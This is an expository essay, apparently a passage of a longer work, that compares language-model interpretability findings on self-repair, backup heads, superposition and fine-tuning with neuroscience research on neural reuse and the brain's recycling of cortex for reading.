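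Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they call this a rough indication. The repair on a token can be many times the direct effect, so they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging. They acknowledge the result could partly mean that normalisation more than makes up for the head on 30% of tokens. They sometimes give the 30% as a share of the self-repair instead, which is a different quantity. In the invented network, 30% of A's direct effect would be 0.6 points and 30% of the repair would be 0.48.

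Small groups of neurons in the last MLP layer did much of the remaining repair. Like head C, many of them opposed the removed head's output in the intact network and opposed it less after the removal. In Llama 7B, the most helpful of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. Which neurons helped most depended on the text. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

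### Backups and released brakes

Removing a component compares only two states, so it can't show whether a later component switches on when the first one fails or was responding to it all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) changes the signal gradually instead. The researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' values on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between them. Then they measured how much each of a set of later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict.

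Ahmad and colleagues found that a later neuron's contribution roughly followed a straight line, *own* + γλ, where *own* is the part that doesn't depend on the altered neurons, γ is the slope, and λ goes from 1 (normal) to −1 (fully reversed). With *own* = 0.2 and γ = −0.5, the neuron contributes −0.3 normally, 0.2 at the halfway point and 0.7 after a full reversal. A backup that switched on at some threshold would instead stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two intermediate values, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues call units with negative slopes counterweights,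 and conclude that self-repair is a permanent coupling that ablation only reveals.

There is good evidence that the response is gradual when averaged over hundreds of prompts. But if a component switched on at a different dose for each prompt, the average could still look much like a line. A negative slope could also come from either a component that suppresses the right answer less or a backup that gradually takes over. The backup head whose contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 was already helping before the removal, so it was not simply suppressing the right answer.

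Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because replacing a neuron's value with one from a similar statement doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) provides evidence for more than one mechanism of compensating for lost heads. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more and the copy-suppression heads almost stopped suppressing. Then they left the retrieval heads in place but cut their direct input to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads did not contribute more. Whatever triggers the backup heads must therefore reach them at least partly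 by an indirect route.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that even without ablation, each layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's in five of seven model families, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, while removing it led the next layer to write something similar, especially early in the network. The pattern is absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found there.

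### Several circuits for one network

If a network has backups, a circuit that reproduces its behaviour may be only one of several that do. Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit of 26 heads with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score. The average gap between the two names' scores was within 0.1 points of the whole network's for the simpler circuit and within 0.46 for the full one. Performance alone would therefore favour the incomplete circuit.

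They therefore added a test of completeness. For any set of components *K* in the circuit *C*, removing *K* from the circuit should have the same result as removing it from the whole network *M*, so that

|F(*C* without *K*) − F(*M* without *K*)|

is small, where F is the average gap. In the toy system from the start, the counting head alone is a circuit that counts perfectly. Once we remove that head, nothing is left of the circuit, but the whole system still counts "three, four, five" because the phrase layer knows the phrase. The circuit is therefore incomplete. Wang and colleagues' own circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a search for difficult sets found differences of up to 3.09 points, 87% of the original gap.

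In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical functions such as exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms could also pass tests of whether they matched the network's internal states. One algorithm for exclusive or calculates "A or B" and "A and B", then subtracts the second from the first. Another calculates "A without B" and "B without A", then combines them. Both give the same answers, but they imply different intermediate calculations inside the network.

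Finding more than one explanation for a behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that the network is degenerate. A degenerate network has separate circuits that can each do the task, so it can still do the task after losing one of them. Two explanations may instead describe the same set of neurons, in which case destroying those neurons ends the behaviour. A better experiment might then rule out one of the explanations.

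### Different training runs

Training starts from random weights, so the same recipe can produce networks with different components doing a job, much as different crabs produce the same rhythm with different circuit settings. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes this comparison. Neurophysiologists know that biological circuits vary, but they still generalise about types of cell by comparing gene expression, function, timing and connections. Trott proposes five ways in which components of different networks could correspond:

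- Functional: they do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they lie at a similar depth in the network.
- Relational: they interact with other components in similar ways.
- Configurational: they occupy similar regions or form similar structures in the space of weights.

The list omits a head's number within its layer because that number is arbitrary. A layer adds its heads' outputs together, so swapping heads 3 and 7 doesn't change the layer's output.

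Trott tested the scheme on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, he recorded how strongly the highest-scoring head attended to that token. This attention usually rose after about 1,000 steps, or roughly two billion tokens, and one curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation. The heads' depth in the network varied considerably more, especially between models of different sizes. Larger models developed the behaviour earlier and more strongly. This is an easy case because attending to the previous token is simple and useful to almost any language model. The attention patterns also don't show what the heads contribute to the output.

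In machine learning, "degeneracy" means that many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies this property. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b* can double the input with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, with *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.5, or with any other pair whose product is 2. But the network has no backup, since setting either weight to zero makes every output zero.

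The theory measures this freedom by how quickly the set of acceptable weights shrinks as we tolerate less error. Here, the acceptable pairs form a band along the curve *ab* = 2. If we cut the tolerated squared error a hundredfold, the band becomes ten times narrower. If the task instead required one particular value for each weight, the acceptable pairs would form a small disc, whose area would shrink a hundredfold. In general, the volume of the acceptable set is roughly proportional to the tolerated error raised to a power called the learning coefficient, which is lower when the weights have more freedom. It is ½ for the band and 1 for the disc.

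Components can back each other up without this kind of freedom. The toy's counting head and phrase layer both finish "three, four", but each also handles prompts that the other can't, so changing either one changes the system's output on some prompts. Conversely, two training runs could produce networks with weights (1, 2) and (4, 0.5) that work in the same way, so different weights alone don't show that networks have different mechanisms.

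### Are backup heads degenerate or redundant?

Nothing in ordinary use removes an attention head, so it is unclear why training would produce backups. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can work without them. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that repair is instead a by-product. On their account, several heads can do a task, and the first to do it leaves a signal that it is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the task. In support, they report that the backup heads started moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers read. They also note that induction heads don't seem to be backed up, so the account can't cover every component.

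Networks can become robust to damage they never encountered in training. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on intact number sequences, but the models could often continue sequences with missing or wrong numbers. Removing all eight heads in any one layer made little difference on average. Garg and Beck treat recovery from damaged input as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

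All attention heads in a network have the same design and differ only in their weights, so we can tell degenerate heads from duplicates only by whether they behave differently on some inputs. Four of the eight backup name movers clearly behave differently from the name movers, but the other four resemble them closely enough that they might be near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would select for exact duplicates, and suggest that heads look redundant when researchers test them on a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda add that backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text without any ablation, so they don't act only when other heads fail. A stronger test would look for sentences that a name mover handles and its backup doesn't, like the words that separate the two reading routes. For example, a backup that copies the subjects of clauses shouldn't help when the right name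 was never a subject.

Much of self-repair is neither degeneracy nor redundancy. After an ablation, normalisation amplifies whatever is left and some components suppress the answer less, but neither effect gives the network another way to find the right name. The size of the repair is therefore weak evidence of how many backups a network has. In the Chinchilla model, attention layers accounted for more of the response to early ablations, but at layer 23 of 32, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLP layers that had stopped suppressing the answer.

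## Does limited capacity explain sharing in both brains and networks?

Limited capacity is the most popular explanation for why one part of a network serves several purposes, and it could also apply to brains. A brain has limited tissue and energy, and a network has a limited number of neurons. Each has more jobs than parts, so some parts must do several jobs. If limited capacity causes sharing in both systems, findings about sharing in one should carry over to the other. However, backup heads are hard to explain this way, because it would be strange for a network short of capacity to use some of it on backups.

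The capacity argument applies differently to two kinds of sharing. When one neuron responds to several unrelated features, sharing saves neurons but causes interference, because you can't tell from that neuron alone which feature is present. A circuit can also perform the same operation for several purposes, which avoids duplicating it and causes interference only if two purposes need it at the same time. Most of the mathematics concerns the first kind of sharing.

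### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze many features into a few dimensions and then recover them. Each feature xᵢ is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has a direction wᵢ for each feature, and these directions are the columns of a table W. It calculates

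h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where h is the compressed version, x′ is the attempt to recover x, and b is a set of constants. Training minimises the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², each weighted by the feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, whether the network showed superposition (storing more features than it has dimensions) depended on how rare the features were. When all five were always present, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

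The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why rarity matters. Suppose the features have directions 1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. If only feature 1 is present, h is positive and the network recovers x₁ exactly, while the ReLU sets the negative second output to zero. Errors occur only when both features are present. The output for the larger feature is then too small by the value of the smaller one, and the output for the smaller one is zero, so both errors equal the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so if each feature is present with probability *p*, the expected loss is *p*² × 2 × 1/6 = *p*²/3. If the network instead stores only feature 1 and always outputs the average for feature 2, the expected loss is the variance of feature 2, *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

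| How often each feature is present | Loss from storing one | Loss from storing both |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% of the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 5% of the time | 0.016 | 0.0008 |

Storing both features is better whenever each is present less than about 57% of the time. When each is present 5% of the time, storing both is about 19 times better, because the two rarely occur together.

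This depends on the ReLU. Without it, each feature would disturb the other's output even when it occurred alone, and storing both would always produce twice as much error as storing one. Elhage and colleagues found that linear networks never store more features than they have dimensions.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure the share of a dimension that a feature occupies, which they call its capacity:

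Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The numerator grows with the length of the feature's direction. The denominator adds up the feature's squared overlap with every direction, including its own. Capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others and 0 for a feature the network doesn't represent.

For the two opposed features, each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1 with the other, so C = 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon, each direction is 72 degrees from two others and 144 degrees from the other two. The dot products are 0.309 and −0.809, and their squares are 0.095 and 0.655. The denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so C = 2/5. The capacities add up to 1 for the pair and 2 for the pentagon, which is the number of dimensions in each case. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed the number of dimensions. The French and dog features from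 the rotation example each have a capacity of 1, even though both neurons there are polysemantic.

We can't tell from capacity whether a later layer can read the features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) places red, green and blue in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, which gives each a capacity of 2/3. Dark red (red 1/3, green and blue 0) then lands on the same point as salmon pink (red 1, green and blue 2/3), so no method of reading the plane can tell them apart. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the colours ever occur together.

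Scherlis and colleagues treat dimensions as a limited resource that a network divides among features. A network that minimises its loss should keep giving a feature more capacity until that capacity would reduce the loss more if it went to another feature. In a toy network that calculates a weighted sum of squares, whether any features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, which measures how far rare, large values dominate a distribution. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. If it is above 3, features of middling importance share dimensions.

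A feature that is present with probability *p*, spread evenly between −1 and 1 when present and zero otherwise, has a kurtosis of 1.8/*p*, which is above 3 when *p* is below 60%. When *p* is 5%, the kurtosis is 36. In that case, features above a certain importance get a dimension each, those below about 6% of that importance get none, and those in between share dimensions. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't produce sharing, because a network that is short of dimensions can also drop features, as it does when they are common.

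### Tissue, energy and wiring

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, so additional tissue would need a lot of energy. Anderson adds that connections also take resources, and cites a study by Christopher Cherniak and colleagues of the 57 areas of the cat's cortex. It found that the areas are arranged so that the total length of wiring is close to the shortest possible, given which areas are connected. The same group reported similar results for the nervous system of *C. elegans* and for the branches of single neurons.

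Reuse saves tissue, because one circuit can replace several, but it tends to lengthen the wiring, because a circuit with many partners can't be next to all of them. Anderson found that language is the most scattered domain, which is not what we would expect of a cortex arranged to keep wires short. He replies that wiring is only one of the costs, and that a layout can be close to optimal overall while some functions are badly placed. He predicts that the badly placed functions will be the recently evolved ones, whose parts have had less time to move closer together.

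In 2006, the philosopher Peter Carruthers discussed the brain's energy use in defending massive modularity, the view that the mind consists mostly of components that can change independently. He argued that if saving energy were the main concern, we would expect as few brain systems as possible, but that new abilities can evolve only if each system can change without disturbing the others. He concluded that there are many modules, which share parts wherever this doesn't reduce efficiency too much, and he cited Anderson's work in support.

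Anderson rejected this support, arguing that energy limits predict more compact brain systems, not necessarily fewer. He also thought the conclusion might not follow, because functions that depend on shared parts can't change independently. Carruthers had compared the mind to a hi-fi system, whose owner can replace the speakers and keep the tape deck. Anderson thinks the brain is more like a boom-box, whose radio and tape player share chips, so changing a chip to improve one may alter the other.

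The disagreement over energy depends on whether maintaining tissue or supporting long connections uses more of it. If maintaining tissue uses more, a brain should have few circuits and use each of them heavily. If long connections use more, it should have compact circuits, and building a second copy of a circuit nearby may take less energy than connecting to a distant original. Anderson's argument is qualitative and doesn't establish which applies.

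Anderson's reply to Carruthers also weakens the common-cause argument. If energy limits favour compact systems, they count against the scattered reuse that he reports, and something else must explain it. Anderson's theory explains it by the availability of existing components. He describes evolution as searching through components of unknown function for a few that happen to be useful together, which would favour reuse even in a brain with tissue to spare. His prediction that older regions have more uses also follows from availability and doesn't require scarcity.

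### One problem at a time

Defenders of modules object that tasks would constantly interfere with one another in a brain full of shared circuits. Anderson answers that an animal seldom needs the same circuit for two tasks at once, because environments "don't pose all their problems all at once". Bad weather rarely arrives together with predators, a chance to mate and a food shortage, and when several demands do coincide, one usually has clear priority.

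This is the closest parallel between the two fields, because sparsity plays the same role in the toy networks. Two features that are each present 5% of the time, independently of each other, coincide in 0.25% of cases, so they rarely interfere when they share a dimension. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that were not independent. The networks put features that never occurred together in opposite directions along a shared dimension, and put features that always occurred together at right angles when the network had enough dimensions.

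Anderson says the protection fails when psychologists design experiments to make tasks compete for the same circuits, and when people who operate complex machinery face many demands at once, sometimes with fatal results. Similarly, superposition can handle more active features in typical cases than in the worst case. Ivanitskiy and colleagues calculated how many features can be active at once before a ReLU readout stops identifying them correctly. With *d* neurons and *n* features whose directions are spread evenly, recovery almost always works for random combinations of up to about *d*/log *n* features. Recovery works for every combination only if fewer than about √*d* features are active. With 10,000 neurons and a million features, and ignoring constant factors, these limits are roughly 700 and 100.

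The parallel has limits. Anderson describes a circuit that serves its uses at different times, and an animal can put off feeding until a predator has gone. A network layer has to handle all of a token's features at once, so it always has to tolerate some interference. Anderson also gives examples of problems that rarely coincide, whereas the toy models specify exactly how often features coincide. In both cases, rarity explains why sharing is tolerable, but something else, such as a shortage of parts, has to explain why sharing occurs.

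### Mixed neurons with room to spare

Neurons can mix features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so a shortage of neurons is not the only cause of sharing. Lecomte et al. showed this in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* by training networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, but with at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on activity. The penalty makes each feature settle on a single neuron, usually the one its random starting weights favour. Sometimes two features start out favouring the same neuron by chance, and that neuron can end up representing both.

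With *n* features and *m* neurons, there are about *n*²/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in *m* chance of landing on the same neuron. In half of these collisions, the two features push the neuron in the same direction, so each disturbs the other's output and training separates them. In the other half, they push in opposite directions, and the ReLU removes the disturbance, so nothing separates them. This predicts about *n*²/4*m* polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 when there are 256 neurons and 4 when there are 4,096, and experiments in this range agreed with the estimate. The expected number falls below one only with more than 16,000 neurons.

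Each training input contained only one feature, so the features that still shared a neuron caused no errors. If two such features sometimes occurred together, the network would make errors, and training could reduce them by moving one feature to another neuron. The result therefore applies best to features that almost never occur together. Mixing also becomes rarer as the network gains neurons. Capacity still matters, but a polysemantic neuron is not by itself evidence that the network has too few neurons.

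In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), larger models had more neurons that responded to a single feature, but the proportion of such neurons was highest when there was one neuron per feature. Neurons also became more polysemantic as features became more common, and almost no single-feature neurons remained once many features were active at once. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, features shared dimensions when they were rare. The number of mixed neurons is therefore a poor measure of superposition.

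Some overlap in language models may come from shared word forms rather than compressed concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that word forms confound the usual measures. For example, a neuron active for both meanings of "bank" may just be responding to the word.

### The same 50 neurons with a different loss

The common-cause argument also predicts that a network with too few neurons will share them. One line of experiments tests this by training networks with 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, each of which applies a ReLU to one input. In an early version, the network seemed to outperform any network that handles 50 of the functions and ignores the rest. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a noisy connection around the neurons that had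 accidentally mixed the inputs into the target outputs. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed that connection. An average of two of the 100 inputs were active at a time. Trained to minimise the squared error, the network learned 50 functions perfectly and ignored the other 50. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, the same network learned all 100 about equally well. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 functions. Every other exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, also led to sharing.

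The exponent determines how much one large error counts relative to several small ones. Suppose a network can either get one function wrong by 1 or get ten functions wrong by 0.4 each. The squared errors add up to 1 for the single failure and 1.6 for the ten small ones, so sacrificing one function is better. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and about 0.26, so spreading the error is better.

Each function in the shared solution has its own combination of neurons. To check this, the researchers placed one function's activations on the neurons of another function that uses the same number of neurons. The output switched to the second function every time.

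Both networks had 50 neurons and 100 functions to compute, so a shortage of neurons can't explain why only one of them shared neurons between functions. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues did share under squared error, but they only had to store and recover features, and each recovered feature had its own ReLU to remove interference. Here the 50 neurons do the computing and nothing removes interference from their output, which is a likely reason why sharing is harder to produce in this task.

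Which kind of penalty a brain faces is an open question. An animal that finds food well but can't detect predators won't live long, so natural selection may penalise a complete failure more than several modest weaknesses. If so, it would favour sharing over dropping abilities, as the fourth-power penalty does.

### What the tasks have in common

Results from networks trained on several tasks suggest that sharing also depends on whether the tasks need the same operations. According to *A tale of two lexica*, Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained two networks of identical design, one to recognise faces and the other to recognise objects. Each did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it. Features that work well for one task therefore do not work very well for the other, which helps explain why networks that learn both tasks tend to process them separately.

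Recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another over time, show the opposite result. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained such networks on many tasks and found that the networks reused the same motifs in different tasks. Motifs are recurring patterns in how a network's activity unfolds, such as settling into a state that holds a value in memory. The standard set has 15 tasks, according to *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, and an input specifies which one the network should perform. In two of them, the network receives an angle, has to remember it after it disappears, and then responds with either that angle or the opposite one. Both tasks need the same kind of memory, so one motif can serve both.

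This resembles Anderson's picture of one working with many uses. The tasks never overlap in time, so a motif never has to serve two at once. But such sharing could have a different cause from superposition. A memory motif that already works for one task helps the network learn the next, and it would do so even if the network had room for 15 separate memories.

One could test the two explanations by training the same network at several widths, once on tasks with steps in common and once on tasks without. If limited capacity drives the reuse of motifs, narrow networks should reuse them more than wide ones. If overlap between tasks drives it, width should make little difference. The nearest equivalent for brains is to compare species with more and less cortex, but those species would also face different tasks.

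## Is fine-tuning a network like learning to read?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a smaller, more specific data set. This can build a new skill out of parts the network already has. The closest human equivalent is learning a skill that evolution can't have prepared the brain for, and reading is the one neuroscientists have studied most.

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, yet in practised readers of any script, a small patch on the underside of the left hemisphere, called the visual word form area, responds more to written words than to other pictures. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed the neuronal recycling hypothesis in 2007 to explain how a recent invention could have a standard place in the brain. They propose that a cultural skill takes over older circuits that are "sufficiently close to the required function and sufficiently plastic"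 (quoted in *A cultural side effect*). Unlike Anderson's redeployment, which happens over the course of evolution, recycling happens within one person's lifetime.

If the hypothesis is right, reading should depend on much the same brain region in everyone, because few circuits are suitable for it. A circuit's older function should constrain how reading works, and may weaken because the same tissue now supports both.

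### Why reading settles where it does

*Let's face it* (Ventura, 2014) lists properties that make this part of the cortex suitable for reading. It favours the centre of gaze, where people see fine detail. Areas closer to its front are better at recognising a shape when the shape's appearance changes. It also has more direct fibres to the language areas. These properties exist before a person learns to read, so the consistent location fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit any other theory in which existing connections decide what tissue does.

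Mirror images show how the older function constrains the new one. The visual system normally treats an object and its mirror image as the same, which is useful for recognising cups but not for telling "b" from "d". *A cultural side effect* describes an experiment in which adults judged whether two pictures showed the same object, whichever way it faced. When the objects were familiar, mirror reversal hardly affected people who had never learned to read, but it interfered with the judgements of readers, including those who had learned as adults. So learning to read slightly impairs object recognition. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* suggests that such impairments may be limited to the visual properties that conflict with reading, because a large study of children found no effect of reading on general tests of visual skill.

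### Adults who did and didn't learn to read

In 2010, Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned as children. The better people read, the more strongly the word area responded to writing. Its response to faces fell slightly, while responses to faces in the right hemisphere rose. *From Action to Cognition* describes this as a shift in balance, because illiterate adults responded to faces about equally in both hemispheres and literate adults responded more in the right. Most of the changes also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults, so these changes don't depend on childhood schooling.

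*Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* describes a rival theory, graded hemispheric specialization, that predicts the same shift. In this theory, words and faces compete for the tissue that handles fine detail. Words compete more strongly on the left, where they can be close to the language areas, and this pushes face processing towards the right. Objects and scenes need less fine detail, so the competition should affect them little. On this view, recycling is one form of a more general competition.

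*Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compared adults in India who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate. Areas that respond to faces, houses and tools were no smaller in readers and had not moved. Letters and faces also produced more similar activity in readers than in non-readers, especially in the left hemisphere. Falk Huettig, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* that the word area is "overlaid" on its neighbours and still responds to other kinds of picture.

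Both studies found that words come to share tissue with other categories, but they differ on whether this weakens the response to faces. The 2010 study found only a small reduction, which a different sample could easily miss. Both studies also compare different people, and people who never went to school differ from those who did in much more than reading, so these comparisons can't show whether a particular patch of cortex changed its function.

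### Following the same children

Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten French 6-year-olds six times, from before they started school until the end of their first year, and eight of them again a year later. The children looked at words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies while watching for a cartoon character. In the first two sessions, no region responded selectively to words. A word-selective area appeared two to four months after school began, in the same place as in adults, and by the end eight of the ten children had a clear one.

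The researchers then found the voxels that preferred words at the end, about 170 per child, and checked how they had responded earlier. Before the children could read, these voxels had responded most to tools, somewhat less to bodies, and hardly at all to faces, and had not been strongly selective for anything. They kept their weak response to tools after they began to respond to words, and the regions for other categories did not shrink or move.

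The study did find one subtle sign of competition. Over the sessions, voxels outside the future word area became more selective among tools, houses, faces and bodies, but voxels inside it did not. Reading may therefore use tissue that has not yet specialised, preventing it from taking on another function later rather than displacing an existing one. The effect was small and came from ten children (p = .025), so it needs replication.

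Nordt, Gomez and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical recycling in high-level visual cortex during childhood development*, followed 29 children for much longer, between one and five years. They collected 128 usable scanning sessions from the children, who were 5 to 12 years old at the start. From ages 5–9 to 13–17, the volume of word-selective cortex roughly doubled, from about 500 to about 1,000 cubic millimetres. Face-selective cortex also grew. Cortex selective for pictures of limbs (hands, arms, feet and legs) shrank by about half.

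These changes happened in the same tissue. In younger children, the patch that became word-selective had a preference for limbs and a negative preference for faces. By their teens, its preference for words had grown and its preference for limbs had fallen to zero. Nordt and colleagues conclude that the brain recycles limb cortex for words and faces, rather than face cortex for words, as earlier accounts had predicted.

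The two studies of children seem to disagree about displacement, but both may be right. The French children saw whole bodies with the heads out of the frame, but no separate limbs. Nordt and colleagues showed both whole bodies and limbs, and found that cortex selective for whole bodies did not change. The French study would therefore probably have missed a loss of limb-selective cortex. It also mostly covered a single school year, whereas the loss took place over many years.

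Reading can't explain all of the loss of limb-selective cortex, however. In the left hemisphere, word-selective cortex grew by 4.1 cubic millimetres a month while limb-selective cortex shrank by 3.8, as if one were replacing the other. In the right hemisphere, limb-selective cortex shrank by 3.4 cubic millimetres a month, although word-selective cortex did not reliably grow. Growing face-selective cortex may account for some of this loss. *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood* offers another explanation: children look at hands more than adults do, and adults look more at text. It adds that this change doesn't readily explain why limb-selective cortex shrinks more on the left, where the word area develops.

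Only a randomised experiment can separate the effect of reading from everything else that happens when a child starts school. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, ran one with 48 children about to start kindergarten. Half spent 30 hours over two weeks learning letters and their sounds, and the other half spent the same time on spoken language with the same teachers. Before and after the lessons, the researchers measured the magnetic fields produced by the children's brains while they looked at words, faces and cars.

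The two courses changed the area's responses differently (p = .0065), but not in the way recycling predicts. The difference came mainly from a weaker response to words in the children who had practised spoken language, which no theory had predicted. The children who learned letters showed only a small, statistically insignificant increase. Within this group, children with larger increases for words also tended to have larger increases for faces (r = 0.48), whereas competition for tissue should produce a negative correlation. Some children may have been more alert at the second measurement, which would raise both responses. The method blurs neighbouring regions, so it could miss an exchange between adjacent patches. Two weeks may also be too short for displacement to occur.

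### Makin and Krakauer's objection to cortical reorganisation

Tamar Makin and John Krakauer (2023) doubt that cortex ever takes over a new function. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, they reviewed classic cases in which the brain seems to reassign tissue after blindness, deafness, amputation or stroke. They argue that in these cases the brain strengthens inputs and abilities that the tissue already had.

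Part of their argument is about how researchers draw cortical maps, which typically label each spot with whatever drives it most and leave out everything else. Suppose a spot responds to the index finger with a strength of 10 and to the middle finger with a strength of 4, so the map labels it "index finger". If surgeons amputate the index finger, the spot's strongest remaining response is 4, to the middle finger. A new map would label the spot "middle finger", as if that finger had taken it over, although the spot's response to the middle finger has not changed.

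De Wit and Matheson raise a related problem. If intact tissue recovered a lost ability by giving up its own function, patients should lose that function as they regain the ability, but reports of such losses seem to be largely absent. In an experiment they cite, sighted volunteers wore blindfolds and trained intensively in braille for five days. Afterwards, magnetic stimulation of their visual cortex interfered with their sense of touch. De Wit and Matheson count this as evidence of reuse. It also fits Makin and Krakauer's view, since five days is very little time to build a circuit for touch but may be enough to strengthen existing connections.

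Better evidence comes from a 2025 study by Hunter Schone, Makin and colleagues, who scanned three people before and after surgeons amputated an arm. Even years later, the map of the missing hand was still there when they tried to move its fingers, and the neighbouring map of the lips had not expanded into it.

The children's maps raise the same question, because a patch can lose its selectivity for limbs just by responding more to words. In the patch that became word-selective, responses to words rose while responses to limbs did not fall significantly. But when Nordt and colleagues repeated the analysis without words in the comparison, the preference for limbs still declined, and in the shrinking limb region, responses to limbs fell. So in at least part of the tissue, stronger responses to words do not fully explain the loss of limb selectivity.

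Neuronal recycling is also a more modest claim than the one Makin and Krakauer reject, that a circuit can start processing new input in a way unrelated to its original function. Dehaene and Cohen require the old and new functions to be similar, which is why reading ends up in tissue that already recognises detailed shapes. In the terms used for neural reuse, the circuit gets a new use but keeps its working, meaning the operation it performs.

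### An image network that learned words

In 2021, Thomas Hannagan, Dehaene, Cohen and a colleague tested recycling directly in an artificial network. They trained a convolutional network, a kind often used to model the visual cortex, to sort photographs into categories. Then they added outputs for written words and trained it to recognise each word regardless of font, size or case, while continuing to train it on photographs.

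A limited set of units became selective for words. Removing them impaired reading specifically, as damage to the word area does in people. Some of these units responded to a particular letter at a particular distance from the start or end of the word, and others to pairs of letters. The network matched the human word area best when only some of its units had favoured connections to the word outputs. These connections represent the links between visual cortex and language areas. The researchers chose which units had them, so the design almost guarantees that word-selective units appear in a consistent location. The more informative result is that ordinary training turned general-purpose visual units into a specialised reading system, with no dedicated mechanism for letters.

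This network is convenient for comparing brains with language models because researchers could inspect the same units before and after it learned to read, as they can before and after fine-tuning a language model.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Samyak Jain and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuning in small transformers whose original abilities they knew exactly. They built some by translating hand-written programs into weights, and trained others on artificial tasks such as counting how often a symbol occurs in a string. After fine-tuning on a different task, a network often appeared to have lost its original ability.

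In most cases, the network still had its original ability. Jain and colleagues could often restore it by removing a small number of weights or neurons, and could read the old answers from the network's internal activations. The network also relearned the original task from far fewer examples than a network that had never known it. They concluded that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" that changes how the network uses its abilities without altering them. Because the tasks were simple and the networks tiny, these results show that fine-tuning can work this way, but not how often it does in commercial models.

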